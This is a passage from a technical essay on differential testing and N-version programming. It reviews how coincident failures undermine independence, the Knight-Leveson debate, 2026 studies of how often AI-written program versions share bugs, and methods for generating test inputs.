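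The effect can be far larger than in the coin example. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programmers get each hard input wrong, and that nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Independence predicts that two versions both fail on 0.005<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0025%, of inputs. In fact they both fail on 0.01 × 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%, which is a hundred times as many. A test on 100,000 inputs would on average give these results:

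| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate right** | 99,250 | 250 |
| **Candidate wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The reference also fails on half of the 500 inputs where the candidate fails. In general this share is E[*t*<sup>2</sup>]/E[*t*], where *t* is the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a given input. The share is higher when failures are concentrated on a few hard inputs. If the same 0.5% failure rate came from 5% of inputs, each of which one programmer in ten gets wrong, the share would be only 10%. A low failure rate alone is therefore weak evidence about whether two programs fail together.

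Comparison misses at most the 250 coincident failures, and it misses all of them only if the wrong outputs are identical every time. They must be identical if the output is a single yes or no, but a payment date can be wrong in many ways. If the wrong programs divided evenly and at random between two wrong dates, about 125 of the 250 failures would appear as disagreements. The launch programs fall between these cases. Two versions that fail on the same input must agree on any of the 241 values that both get wrong, but they may get different values wrong, and then their outputs differ.

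Correcting every disagreement between two programs leaves only the failures they share. Suppose the programs give the same wrong output whenever both fail, and the tester corrects all 500 disagreements. The candidate and the reference then fail on the same 250 inputs and no others. A third program from the same population would be right on about half of those inputs, exposing about 125 more errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

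### Making different inputs difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to versions that come from different development processes. If *t<sub>A</sub>*(*x*) and *t<sub>B</sub>*(*x*) are the chances of failure under processes *A* and *B*, the chance that both versions fail is

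E[*t<sub>A</sub>t<sub>B</sub>*] = E[*t<sub>A</sub>*]E[*t<sub>B</sub>*] + Cov(*t<sub>A</sub>*, *t<sub>B</sub>*).

Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions from different processes can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose each process has its own 1% of hard inputs, again with a 50% chance of failure on each. If no input is hard for both processes, the versions never fail together. If half of each process's hard inputs are also hard for the other, both versions fail on 0.125% of inputs. That is half the rate for two versions from one process, but still fifty times the rate expected if failures were independent.

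Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe how developers try to make programs fail on different inputs by "forcing diversity", which means requiring different languages, data structures or algorithms. This helps only if it changes which inputs are difficult. Two teams that write the payment function in Pascal and C still have to understand the same sentence in the specification about the last day of the month. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* reports that the early experiments found little connection between the programming language and the number of common faults in specification or design.

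Some pairs of faults are negatively dependent. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor. Bishop describes a follow-up in which researchers could switch the known faults on one at a time and measure how often any two caused failures together. Some pairs coincided far more often than chance would predict, and others far less. In one pair, the fault in the first program could only produce a wrong 1, and the fault in the second only a wrong 0. Because the correct value is either 0 or 1, these two faults could never make both programs wrong on the same input.

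The PODS researchers also found groups of faults that caused failures on the same inputs although the faults had little in common. The cause was error masking. An OR returns true if any of its conditions is true, so one true condition can hide an error in another. Suppose two versions each miscalculate one condition with probability *q*, independently, and the other conditions are all false with probability *P*<sub>0</sub>. Each version then fails visibly with probability *qP*<sub>0</sub>, and both fail with probability *q*<sup>2</sup>*P*<sub>0</sub>. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability (*qP*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, which is smaller by a factor of 1/*P*<sub>0</sub>. If the other conditions are all false on one input in fifty, the versions fail together fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

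Knight and Leveson's task contains many ORs of this kind. Bishop estimates that masking could multiply coincident failures there by ten or even a hundred, so he regards the task as something of a worst case. The average pair of launch programs failed together 36 times as often as expected by chance, which is within that range, so masking may explain much of the result. It cannot explain all of it, because the students also made similar mistakes. A tester can reduce masking by comparing intermediate values as well as the final answer.

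### The dispute

Knight and Leveson's result provoked years of argument. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they answer objections by Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles had developed N-version programming, and by his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph.

Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process", without the discipline that N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. Their programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen unusually difficult inputs.

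Kelly and Joseph thought that better testing would have removed the shared faults, and Joseph called 200 acceptance cases too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs. The acceptance test was only meant to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment, and a longer one would have removed the faults they wanted to study. They also doubted that testing is particularly good at removing shared faults, since test writers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

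The critics' own data give some support to this doubt. In the UCLA experiment they cited most, six teams worked in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included one identical pair, and so did the 11 found afterwards. Bishop reports a similar pattern in a German reactor experiment, in which faults in the specification made up 12 of the 104 faults at first but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a candidate that has passed a good test suite may share a larger proportion of its remaining errors with its reference than it did before testing.

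Another objection, from Joseph, was that Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases in which the wrong outputs differed, because an N-version system gives a wrong result only when versions make similar errors on the same input. They replied that a system which cannot produce an answer has also failed. That is surely right for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction is more useful to a tester, who can detect an error by comparing outputs as long as they differ.

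Avizienis and Lyu also pointed out that the launch specification was only six pages long and that one student had needed just 327 lines of code. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, and the programs written from it had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson considered both tasks small. They said the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Whoever writes a reference implementation should therefore receive the requirement and as little as possible of the candidate's design.

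Finally, the critics objected that the programmers were students working for a class. But the UCLA programmers were also students, though they were paid. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

The critics never showed that failures were independent. They had counted identical faults, but faults that look unrelated can cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led group that included Kelly ran the statistical test on another twenty programs and also rejected independence. The 2026 repetition with coding agents also suggests that failures are not independent. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent for their task, not that a second version was useless. The critics had a stronger case about how much a second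 version helps.

### How much a second version helps

Majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the voting figure would have been about one in a million.

Pairs of programs are more informative to a tester than majorities, and Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla studied pairs on a much larger scale. Almeida and colleagues report that van der Meulen and Revilla used tens of thousands of programs submitted to an online programming site, and measured the effect of pairing programs and of pairing languages. With so many versions of one program, a researcher can estimate *t*(*x*) directly for each input, though only for small puzzles such as deciding whether *n*! is divisible by *m*. Almeida and colleagues use the same measure as the earlier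 work, which they call *R*: the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average rate at which both programs in a pair fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, *R* is E[*t*]/E[*t*<sup>2</sup>], so 1/*R* is the share of a candidate's failures that occur on inputs where the reference also fails.

If the programs failed independently, *R* would equal one divided by the failure rate, so it should rise as programs become more reliable. To test this, the researchers repeatedly remove the least reliable programs and recalculate *R* for the rest.

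The published counts from two experiments, and the worked example above, give very different values of *R*:

| | Versions | Average failures per version | Average coincident failures per pair | *R* | *R* under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson (1,000,000 inputs) | 27 | 702 | 13 | 54 | about 1,900 |
| Cai and colleagues (100,000 inputs) | 34 | 139 | 0.1 | about 1,400 | about 1,200 |
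| Worked example (100,000 inputs) | – | 500 | 250 | 2 | 200 |

The second row comes from *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005). In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong each wrote a C program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. After acceptance testing, 30 of the 34 programs never failed on 100,000 random inputs. Only two pairs of programs failed on the same inputs, one pair on 25 inputs and the other on 32. If the programs had failed independently, about 63 coincident failures would be expected, compared with the 57 observed.

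These results do not show that the programs failed independently. One of the two pairs that failed together did so three times as often as independence predicts, while another pair should have failed together on about 17 inputs and never did. Both pairs that failed together included the same poorly written program, whose team had entered some intermediate results by hand to suit a particular test case. All 34 teams also seem to have faced the same set of about 1,200 acceptance tests, and a common set of tests can filter out shared mistakes. Before acceptance, 13 of the programs had the same fault in assigning the display mode, in one of the simplest parts of the task. An input can be "hard" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense just because many people are careless about it.

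Cai and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of three versions was about 15,000 times as reliable as one version. However, they count each failing pair in only one group of three, when each pair belongs to 32. The corrected figure is about 460 times, which is still a large gain.

The twenty programs that NASA's teams wrote for the same sensor task in 1985 failed together much more often than those in Cai and colleagues' project. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to NASA's specification, which still contained errors that the teams had to correct as they worked, and partly to their own project's better training and tidier procedure. Because the projects differed in all these ways at once, the comparison does not show how much each one mattered. Estimates of the gain from using three NASA versions also differ. Bishop gives a factor of 4, the rates in Knight and Leveson's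 reply imply 30, and Cai and colleagues calculate between 80 and 330.

Industrial experience does not settle the question. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of catastrophic failures due to software design in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions, including Airbus flight controls, but too little data to tell whether spending the same money another way would have made the systems more reliable. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements. A tester who isolates the person writing a reference loses similar help, unless that person can ask someone who understands the requirement and has not seen the candidate.

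The most direct evidence for differential testing comes from experiments that compared the versions to find faults. Bishop reports that when researchers repeated the PODS tests by running three programs against each other, they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In a study of the launch programs, comparison found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did, and in another experiment it found 123 of 270. The results differ partly because the researchers handled disagreements differently. The PODS team examined all three programs after a disagreement. The other two studies counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, so they counted none when two wrong programs outvoted a correct one. The PODS team also repaired faults and ran the tests again, which exposed errors that the earlier faults had hidden. The new comparisons revealed a fault that the original project's finished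 programs shared because of an incorrect acceptance test. The researchers had until then treated those programs as perfect.

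## Using a second AI-written version as the reference

People wrote all the versions in those experiments. A tester who uses a language model to write the reference needs the same measurements for AI-written code, which three studies from 2026 provide. One repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, another compares twelve models on contest problems, and the third pairs AI-written programs with human-written ones.

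### The launch program, written by coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the unchanged 1986 specification to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models in total and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, with one attempt for each of the 69 combinations of model and language. The agents received the same supporting material as the students, and the prompt contained no suggested algorithm.

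Twelve of the 69 runs did not deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four delivered one that gave a wrong output on at least one of 200 random acceptance tests. The agents got no second chance, as Shape of Code points out. The other 48 versions ran on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. Most of the remaining 21 failed on a few hundred inputs each, and one failed on 10,469.

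Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess among the students, but the one bad version distorts it by raising the expected count. By a rough calculation, about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve that version. Among the 17 Rust versions alone, there were 419 coincident failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

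The 21 faulty versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if sixteen versions all match one another (120 pairs) and two others match each other. The sixteen appear to share a set of 419 failing inputs, since that is the number of coincident failures within each language. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to one mistaken shortcut about circles. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random acceptance tests, so the screening was unlikely to catch it.

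The agents' versions shared far more of their failures than the students' versions did in 1986. A second student's version shared less than 2% of the first one's failures, or at most about 4% if the worst program is excluded. For the agents' versions, the sixteen matching programs alone put the share above 11%, or above 26% if the worst version is excluded. The agents made fewer kinds of mistake than the students but repeated one of them many times.

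### One candidate and one reference

Ron and colleagues report results for the whole population and for votes among three versions. For differential testing, if the candidate is one of the 21 faulty versions and the reference is any of the other 47, there are 21 × 47 = 987 pairings. The table below is calculated from the published pair counts and is not a result in the paper.

| How the reference behaves | Pairings | Share | What comparison shows on the million inputs |
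|---|---|---|---|
| It never fails | 567 | 57% | Every failure of the candidate |
| It shares no more failures with the candidate than chance predicts | 112 | 11% | All or nearly all of the candidate's failures |
| It shares some failures with the candidate | 66 | 7% | At least one disagreement, but possibly few of the candidate's failures |
| It fails on exactly the same inputs | 242 | 25% | Nothing, if the wrong outputs also match |

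The last row is conditional because the published counts record which inputs each version failed on, not whether two versions returned the same wrong values. But most of the versions involved took the same shortcut in the same two of the fifteen conditions, so their wrong outputs probably match, which makes 25% a reasonable estimate as well as an upper limit.

A tester doesn't usually know in advance that the candidate is faulty. If both programs are chosen at random from the 48, the candidate has a 44% chance of being faulty. Of the 48 × 47 = 2,256 possible pairings, up to 944 would produce no disagreement: 702 in which neither program ever fails and 242 in which both fail identically. A million agreements therefore reduce the chance that the candidate is faulty only from 44% to 242/944, or 26%. Most of the faulty candidates in those 242 pairings, however, give a wrong answer only about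 four times in 10,000.

Any of the eleven admitted Codex versions, used as the reference, would have exposed every faulty version in the study, because none of the eleven had failures. But the tester would have needed to know this beforehand, and eleven programs for one task are weak evidence that Codex would do as well on another. Still, these results suggest that it is worth using the most reliable reference available, even when a weaker model would look more independent.

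### Does a vote among three versions help?

Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about majority voting. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three failed. Single versions averaged 387 failures and groups averaged 131, with 11,844 groups never failing. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

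In most of those 11,844 groups, the lack of failures doesn't depend on differences between versions. If two of the three versions never fail, the majority is always right, whatever the third one does. With 27 failure-free versions, there are 10,296 such groups, or 87% of the 11,844. Voting was really tested only in the 7,000 groups with at most one failure-free version, and 1,548 of those (22%) had no failures.

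The fall in the average also depends heavily on the version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions drops from 387 to 173. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, which limits how much that version can have added to the groups' average, so the groups' average without it must be between 112 and 140. The improvement is then between 1.2 and 1.6 times, instead of threefold as in the headline figures.

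Voting protects against a single very bad version, which may be useful to someone who can't tell good versions from bad ones. But it can't correct an error that 16 of 48 versions share. At the 95th percentile, single versions failed on 429 inputs and voting groups of three failed on 419.

### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

We cannot tell from one task whether the circle shortcut was bad luck. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. One prompt asked for a plain solution, another for step-by-step reasoning first, and a third for an unconventional solution. Five samples for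 each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem.

Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed a basic screen of three tests. Another 40.2% passed every test and 19.0% were partly correct. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, with inputs of the largest permitted size, for example.

Suppose two programs fail *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> of *T* tests. If each program's failures fell on random tests, the programs would share *F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>/*T* failures on average. The overlap score is the number they actually share minus this average, divided by the standard deviation. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they actually share two, the score is 1.6, and if they share all three, it is 3.

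The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned on difficult inputs. This is probably right, but the two scores exaggerate the difference because the maximum score is higher for edge cases. Two programs with identical failures score √(*T* − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20.6 tests. As fractions of those maximums, the averages are roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

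The study also measures how much majority voting helps in groups of three or five programs. For each group, it calculates how often the majority would be right if the programs failed independently. For example, if three programs each passed 90% of tests and failed independently, the majority would be right on 97.2% of them. The study then compares the actual gain from voting with the gain expected under independence, counting a problem as solved only if the majority passed every test. Voting achieved 43% of the expected gain in groups of three and 44% in groups of five. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figures were 27% and 24%.

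Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 seems high, because by the paper's own counts only about 68% of the programs that survived the screen passed every test. Averaging problem by problem may explain some of the gap. No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

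In Nogueira and colleagues' data, three samples from one model delivered about a quarter of what independent attempts would. This matters for the method of He and colleagues, which treats each sample as an independent attempt.

Voting results understate how many faults comparison can catch, though, because two wrong outputs count as a failure even when they differ. Some of the shared failures were also easy to notice without a reference. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and, where the overlap was highest, found many that failed in obvious ways. In one problem, programs looped through millions of steps instead of using a formula, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. In another, they all crashed because they reserved too much local memory. Two programs that both time out would count as agreeing only if the tester didn't treat a timeout as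 a failure.

In a problem with low overlap, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues consider such variety an illusion of diversity. It can still help a tester, who needs two programs to fail on different inputs, even if the underlying cause is the same.

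### Pairing AI-written and human-written programs

Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs directly. They asked 14 models for up to 24,800 programs for each of three short puzzles, and compared them with thousands of human-written solutions from before language models were in common use. Each pair is a *one-out-of-two* system, which fails only if both programs fail on the same test. These failures also remain after a tester has corrected every disagreement, so the results fit differential testing better than voting figures do.

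These are their main values of *R*, the ratio of a single program's failure rate to a pair's, at two levels of reliability reached by removing the least reliable programs:

| Puzzle | Average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*n* + 1 (longest cycle in a range) | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
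| Factovisors (does *m* divide *n*!?) | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials (prime factors of *n*!) | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | – | 100,000 |

For the first two puzzles, a human program and an AI program were less likely to fail on the same input than two programs from the same source. In some of the 3*n* + 1 pools, the mixed pairs failed together even less often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

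Some of these ratios mainly measure how many perfect programs a pool contains. Factors and Factorials has only 99 tests, so any faulty program fails on at least 1% of them. A pool can average one failure in 100,000 only if it contains one or two faulty programs among many perfect ones. The formula can pair a program with itself, because it draws the two members of a pair separately. If no two of the few faulty programs fail on the same test, *R* equals the number of programs in the pool. There were 2,091 perfect human programs and 1,205 perfect AI programs, and the ratios are 2,093 and 1,206. The human advantage in the last row is therefore a difference in pool size and doesn't measure how differently the programs fail.

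The same effect lowers the other same-source figures but not the mixed ones, because a mixed pair can never contain the same program twice. Without self-pairs, the human figure for Factovisors would be about 340 instead of 212. The mixed figure would still be higher, but by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.9.

A weak partner can also produce a high ratio. When Almeida and colleagues paired human 3*n* + 1 programs with programs from locally run open-weight models, *R* exceeded 2.9 million. They warn against taking this figure at face value, because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. The local models failed often and roughly at random, so their failures rarely coincided with the humans' few failures. On Factovisors, commercial models were much better partners for human programs, with a ratio of 1,251 compared with 167 for local models.

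The unfiltered pools better match the situation of a tester who has one program of unknown quality. Almeida and colleagues report figures for these pools by *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, *R* for two AI programs was 3.51 on 3*n* + 1, 4.73 on Factovisors and 1.15 on Factors and Factorials, which means that when one program failed, the second also failed in 28%, 21% and 87% of cases. For a human program paired with an AI program, the ratios were about 2.3, 15 and 8, so using a human program helped a great deal on the last two puzzles but not on 3*n* + 1.

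Formatting errors probably explain the 87%. Most human programs solved Factors and Factorials, while the models failed on almost every test. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models did not produce the exact layout the puzzle required. If so, two AI-written programs could print the same wrong layout, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Comparing either program's output with that of a human-written reference would reveal it.

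About 43% of the human programs for 3*n* + 1 failed on the same 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, compared with 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. The tests consist of every pair of a first number from 1 to 100 and a second from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of those pairs. The programs that failed probably assumed that the smaller number always comes first. The models may have avoided this mistake because published solutions to this well-known puzzle discuss it, and Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen similar material in training. Models would not have that help with a company's private billing rules, which will not have been discussed online.

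These human programmers worked without AI. A colleague who writes the reference with an AI assistant may introduce the assistant's mistakes into it, so a tester who wants an independent human reference should ask for one written without AI.

### Changing the model, agent, language or prompt

A tester who must use a second AI-written version can still choose how it differs from the candidate. Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. both compare versions that share a feature with versions that don't. The percentages in the table are calculated from the pair counts in Ron et al.

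| What changes | Faulty pairs with identical failures (Ron and colleagues) | Share of the possible gain from three-version voting (Nogueira and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not reported separately | 0.27 with the same model, 0.44 with different models |
| Coding agent | 34 of 52 (65%) with the same agent, 87 of 158 (55%) with different agents | Not tested |
| Language | 40 of 64 (63%) with the same language, 81 of 146 (55%) with different languages | 0.37 with the same language, 0.44 with different languages |
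| Prompt | Not tested | 0.41 with the same prompt, 0.44 with different prompts |

Changing the model helps most. The agent's effect is hard to separate from the model's, because in the experiment Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models and Codex ran only OpenAI's. If anything, that makes the small difference between 65% and 55% more discouraging, since changing the agent usually meant changing the company behind the model too.

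Averages over all models hide large differences between pairs. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overlap score of only 0.80 on ordinary tests, compared with 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash also achieved 0.59 of the possible gain from three-version voting. Anyone who plans to use this method regularly could run a few models on old tasks with known answers and choose the pair that least often fails together.

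The studies disagree about which models to combine. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoid the simple errors that weaker models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on other tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, also agreed more. Code resembles a multiple-choice question much more when it outputs a yes or no than when it outputs a long list of numbers. It would be unwise to assume that two excellent models make different mistakes just because they make few.

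The two studies also disagree about whether using different languages makes versions fail more independently. On 3*n* + 1, at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of 44,378 for AI-written C++ and Java programs paired with each other, compared with 4,790 for pairs of AI programs drawn without regard to language. They conclude that a change of language makes a model construct the solution differently. But 44,378 is more than twice what independence would give. At this failure rate, programs fail an average of only 0.25 tests out of 5,000, and Almeida and colleagues caution that a single type of fault can dominate such depleted pools. On Factovisors, pairing C++ with Java gave a ratio of 349 for AI programs and 817 for human ones. In Ron and colleagues' data, by contrast, 81 pairs of versions in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

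Much of this conflict can be resolved by separating the mistakes that a change of language can affect from those it can't. A program based on a wrong idea about circles will be wrong in both Pascal and Rust. But integer overflow, one of the faults that Nogueira and colleagues found, depends on the language. Python's integers grow as needed, so a Python reference can expose an overflow in a C candidate. Using a different language for the reference is therefore worthwhile for finding faults in arithmetic, memory and libraries, but not for finding misunderstandings of the requirement. It should also be a language that the model writes well. Of the 21 programs that Ron and colleagues excluded, 10 were in Pascal, and about two thirds of the AI-written Pascal programs for 3*n* + 1 failed every test or did not compile.

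Prompts had almost no effect in Nogueira and colleagues' study, even prompts for something unconventional. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) gives some reason to think a different kind of prompt would do better. It measures the number of distinct algorithms in a set of correct programs with a score that runs from 1, if all the programs are alike, to the number of programs, if they are all different. Human solutions to the paper's 1,000 test problems scored 14.3 on average. The most varied of 24 models scored 4.8, and all 24 models together scored 6.7. But a single model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 8.8 when repeatedly asked for a solution different from the ones it had already produced.

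The difference probably arose because Nogueira and colleagues' prompt asked for an unusual solution without showing the model its previous ones. But Jangra and Muresan looked only at correct programs, and a new algorithm may still contain the old misunderstanding. Even when the models were told to use an approach they did not normally choose, their solutions matched it only 34.7% of the time, up from 15.4%. Asking for a different algorithm takes little enough effort to be worth trying, provided that the tester checks whether the model has used one.

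Raising the temperature helps somewhat but produces fewer valid programs. Almeida and colleagues tried five temperature settings on Factovisors, and the number of valid programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest to 1,964 at the highest. A higher temperature made no difference when the other program was human-written.

Whatever the tester changes between versions, different-looking code is weak evidence that they will fail differently. *PatchyBFT* (2026) describes a system that uses several models to write variants of fault-tolerant software, so that a bug typical of one model doesn't appear in every variant. The system checks that each variant is not a copy of an earlier one and compiles to a different binary. These checks catch duplicates, but Ron and colleagues' matching Pascal and Rust versions would easily pass them.

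### Newer models and larger programs

None of the three main studies covers the strongest models available in October 2026. Ron and colleagues' list ends with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and most of the models in the other two studies are older or smaller. The tasks are also small, consisting of contest problems, three puzzles and a six-page specification. Nogueira and colleagues argue that their problems should favour independence because they are precise and have a single correct behaviour, whereas real projects have vague and changing requirements. Vague requirements could plausibly lead to shared misunderstandings, but a larger program also leaves more design decisions to its author, and the very large compilers that Regehr tested almost never shared a wrong result.

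Newer models may stop making the circle error in the launch program, but their remaining errors may be no more independent. Derek Jones of Shape of Code raised the subject on a system-safety mailing list, and Thomas (2026) replied in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that several language models may share weaknesses, as similarly taught people do. Thomas hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications.

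The most recent work on larger programs leaves that question open. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities, including grep, make and less, from their manuals. They did not let it read the existing source code or run the installed programs. When they fed both sets of programs random and mutated inputs, the AI-written versions were usually at least as reliable as the human-written ones. The AI-written versions had fewer memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but more hangs.

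This difference, like Almeida and colleagues' mixed pairs, suggests that a long-established human program would be a useful reference for an AI-written utility. However, Shafique and colleagues tested for crashes and hangs, not wrong output, and their overall failure rates do not show how often both versions of a utility fail on the same input. They now have two versions of each of the ten programs and a supply of test inputs, so comparing the outputs directly would be a natural next experiment.

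## Generating the shared inputs

The random inputs that Shafique and colleagues used to crash Linux utilities may be little use for comparing outputs. Most random inputs are malformed, and two versions of a program that both reject an input agree without running the code the tester wants to check. The tester therefore has to decide which inputs are valid and generate many that exercise different behaviour.

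### The valid domain

The payment function takes a date, so "31 February" is outside its domain. One program may raise an error for it and another may return 31 March, but this disagreement indicates a bug only if the requirement covers impossible dates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by adding a *contract* to each function, which is a set of assertions, such as *n* > 0, that the caller must guarantee. Their system, EvalPlus, discarded every generated input that broke the contract.

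Taking the contract from the requirement is safest, because a contract taken from the reference can hide the reference's mistakes. If the reference crashes on an empty list and the tester concludes that lists must not be empty, nobody will find out how the candidate handles one. In the 3*n* + 1 puzzle, many human programmers seem to have assumed that the smaller number comes first. A tester who made the same assumption would have excluded every test that exposed it.

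A generator can produce inputs freely and discard the invalid ones, or it can build valid inputs directly. Discarding works well when most inputs are valid. But if a function accepts only palindromes, only about one in 12 million random strings of ten lower-case letters is valid. It is much better to pick five letters at random and append them in reverse order.

The tester can sometimes run both implementations on every possible input. For example, the years 2000 to 2099 contain 36,525 dates, and a computer can quickly run two payment functions on all of them. If the functions agree on every date, they are equivalent on that domain. But a function of two such dates has about 1.3 billion possible inputs, and most programs have far more, so the tester usually has to choose a sample.

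### What each kind of generator tends to miss

*Random sampling* draws every input from one fixed distribution, regardless of the code. It tends to miss faults that few inputs trigger. Suppose a payment function follows every rule except that it gives February 28 days even in leap years. In a leap year, it returns the wrong date for 29, 30 and 31 January. It also returns the wrong date for 28 and 29 February, because it treats the 28th as the last day of the month. That makes 125 wrong dates in the century, or one in 292, and a test on 200 random dates will miss them all about half the time.

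Random sampling does even worse when a bug appears only if parts of the input are related. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT wrote a function that should return the common elements of two lists in ascending order. The function sorted them but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The order can be wrong only if the lists share at least two elements. If a tester fills each list with five different random numbers between one and a million, the lists will share two or more about once in five billion attempts.

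*Boundary cases* are inputs on either side of a point where the required behaviour changes. For the payment function, testing the last three days of every month in one ordinary year and one leap year takes 72 dates and covers all five that the February fault affects. But a tester who reads only the requirement will not know about boundaries that exist only in the code. For example, if a candidate counts days from 1 January 2000 in a signed 16-bit integer, the count overflows on 18 September 2089, a date the requirement gives no reason to try. Random sampling would find this fault quickly, because a tenth of the century's dates fall on or after that day.

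*Mutation* starts from valid inputs, such as existing tests or production data, and makes small random changes. EvalPlus chooses each change by data type. It changes a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string or list, and applies the same rules to the items inside a list. Each valid result can then be mutated again. EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs, which helps with related inputs such as the two lists. One of the original tests used [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and it missed the fault because the set of common elements, 2, 3 and 4, happens to come out in ascending order. If the second list also contains 8, Python's standard implementation lists the set as 8, 2, 3, 4, which exposes the fault.

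Mutation tends to miss inputs that are far from its starting points. If each change adds or subtracts 1, mutating a test that contains the number 3 will not produce a number above two billion, where a signed 32-bit integer overflows.

*Coverage-guided fuzzing* also changes existing inputs, but the fuzzer records which code each input runs and keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a program checks a four-byte header one byte at a time. Random bytes pass the check about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random, and keeps each input that gets one byte further, needs about 4,000 attempts.

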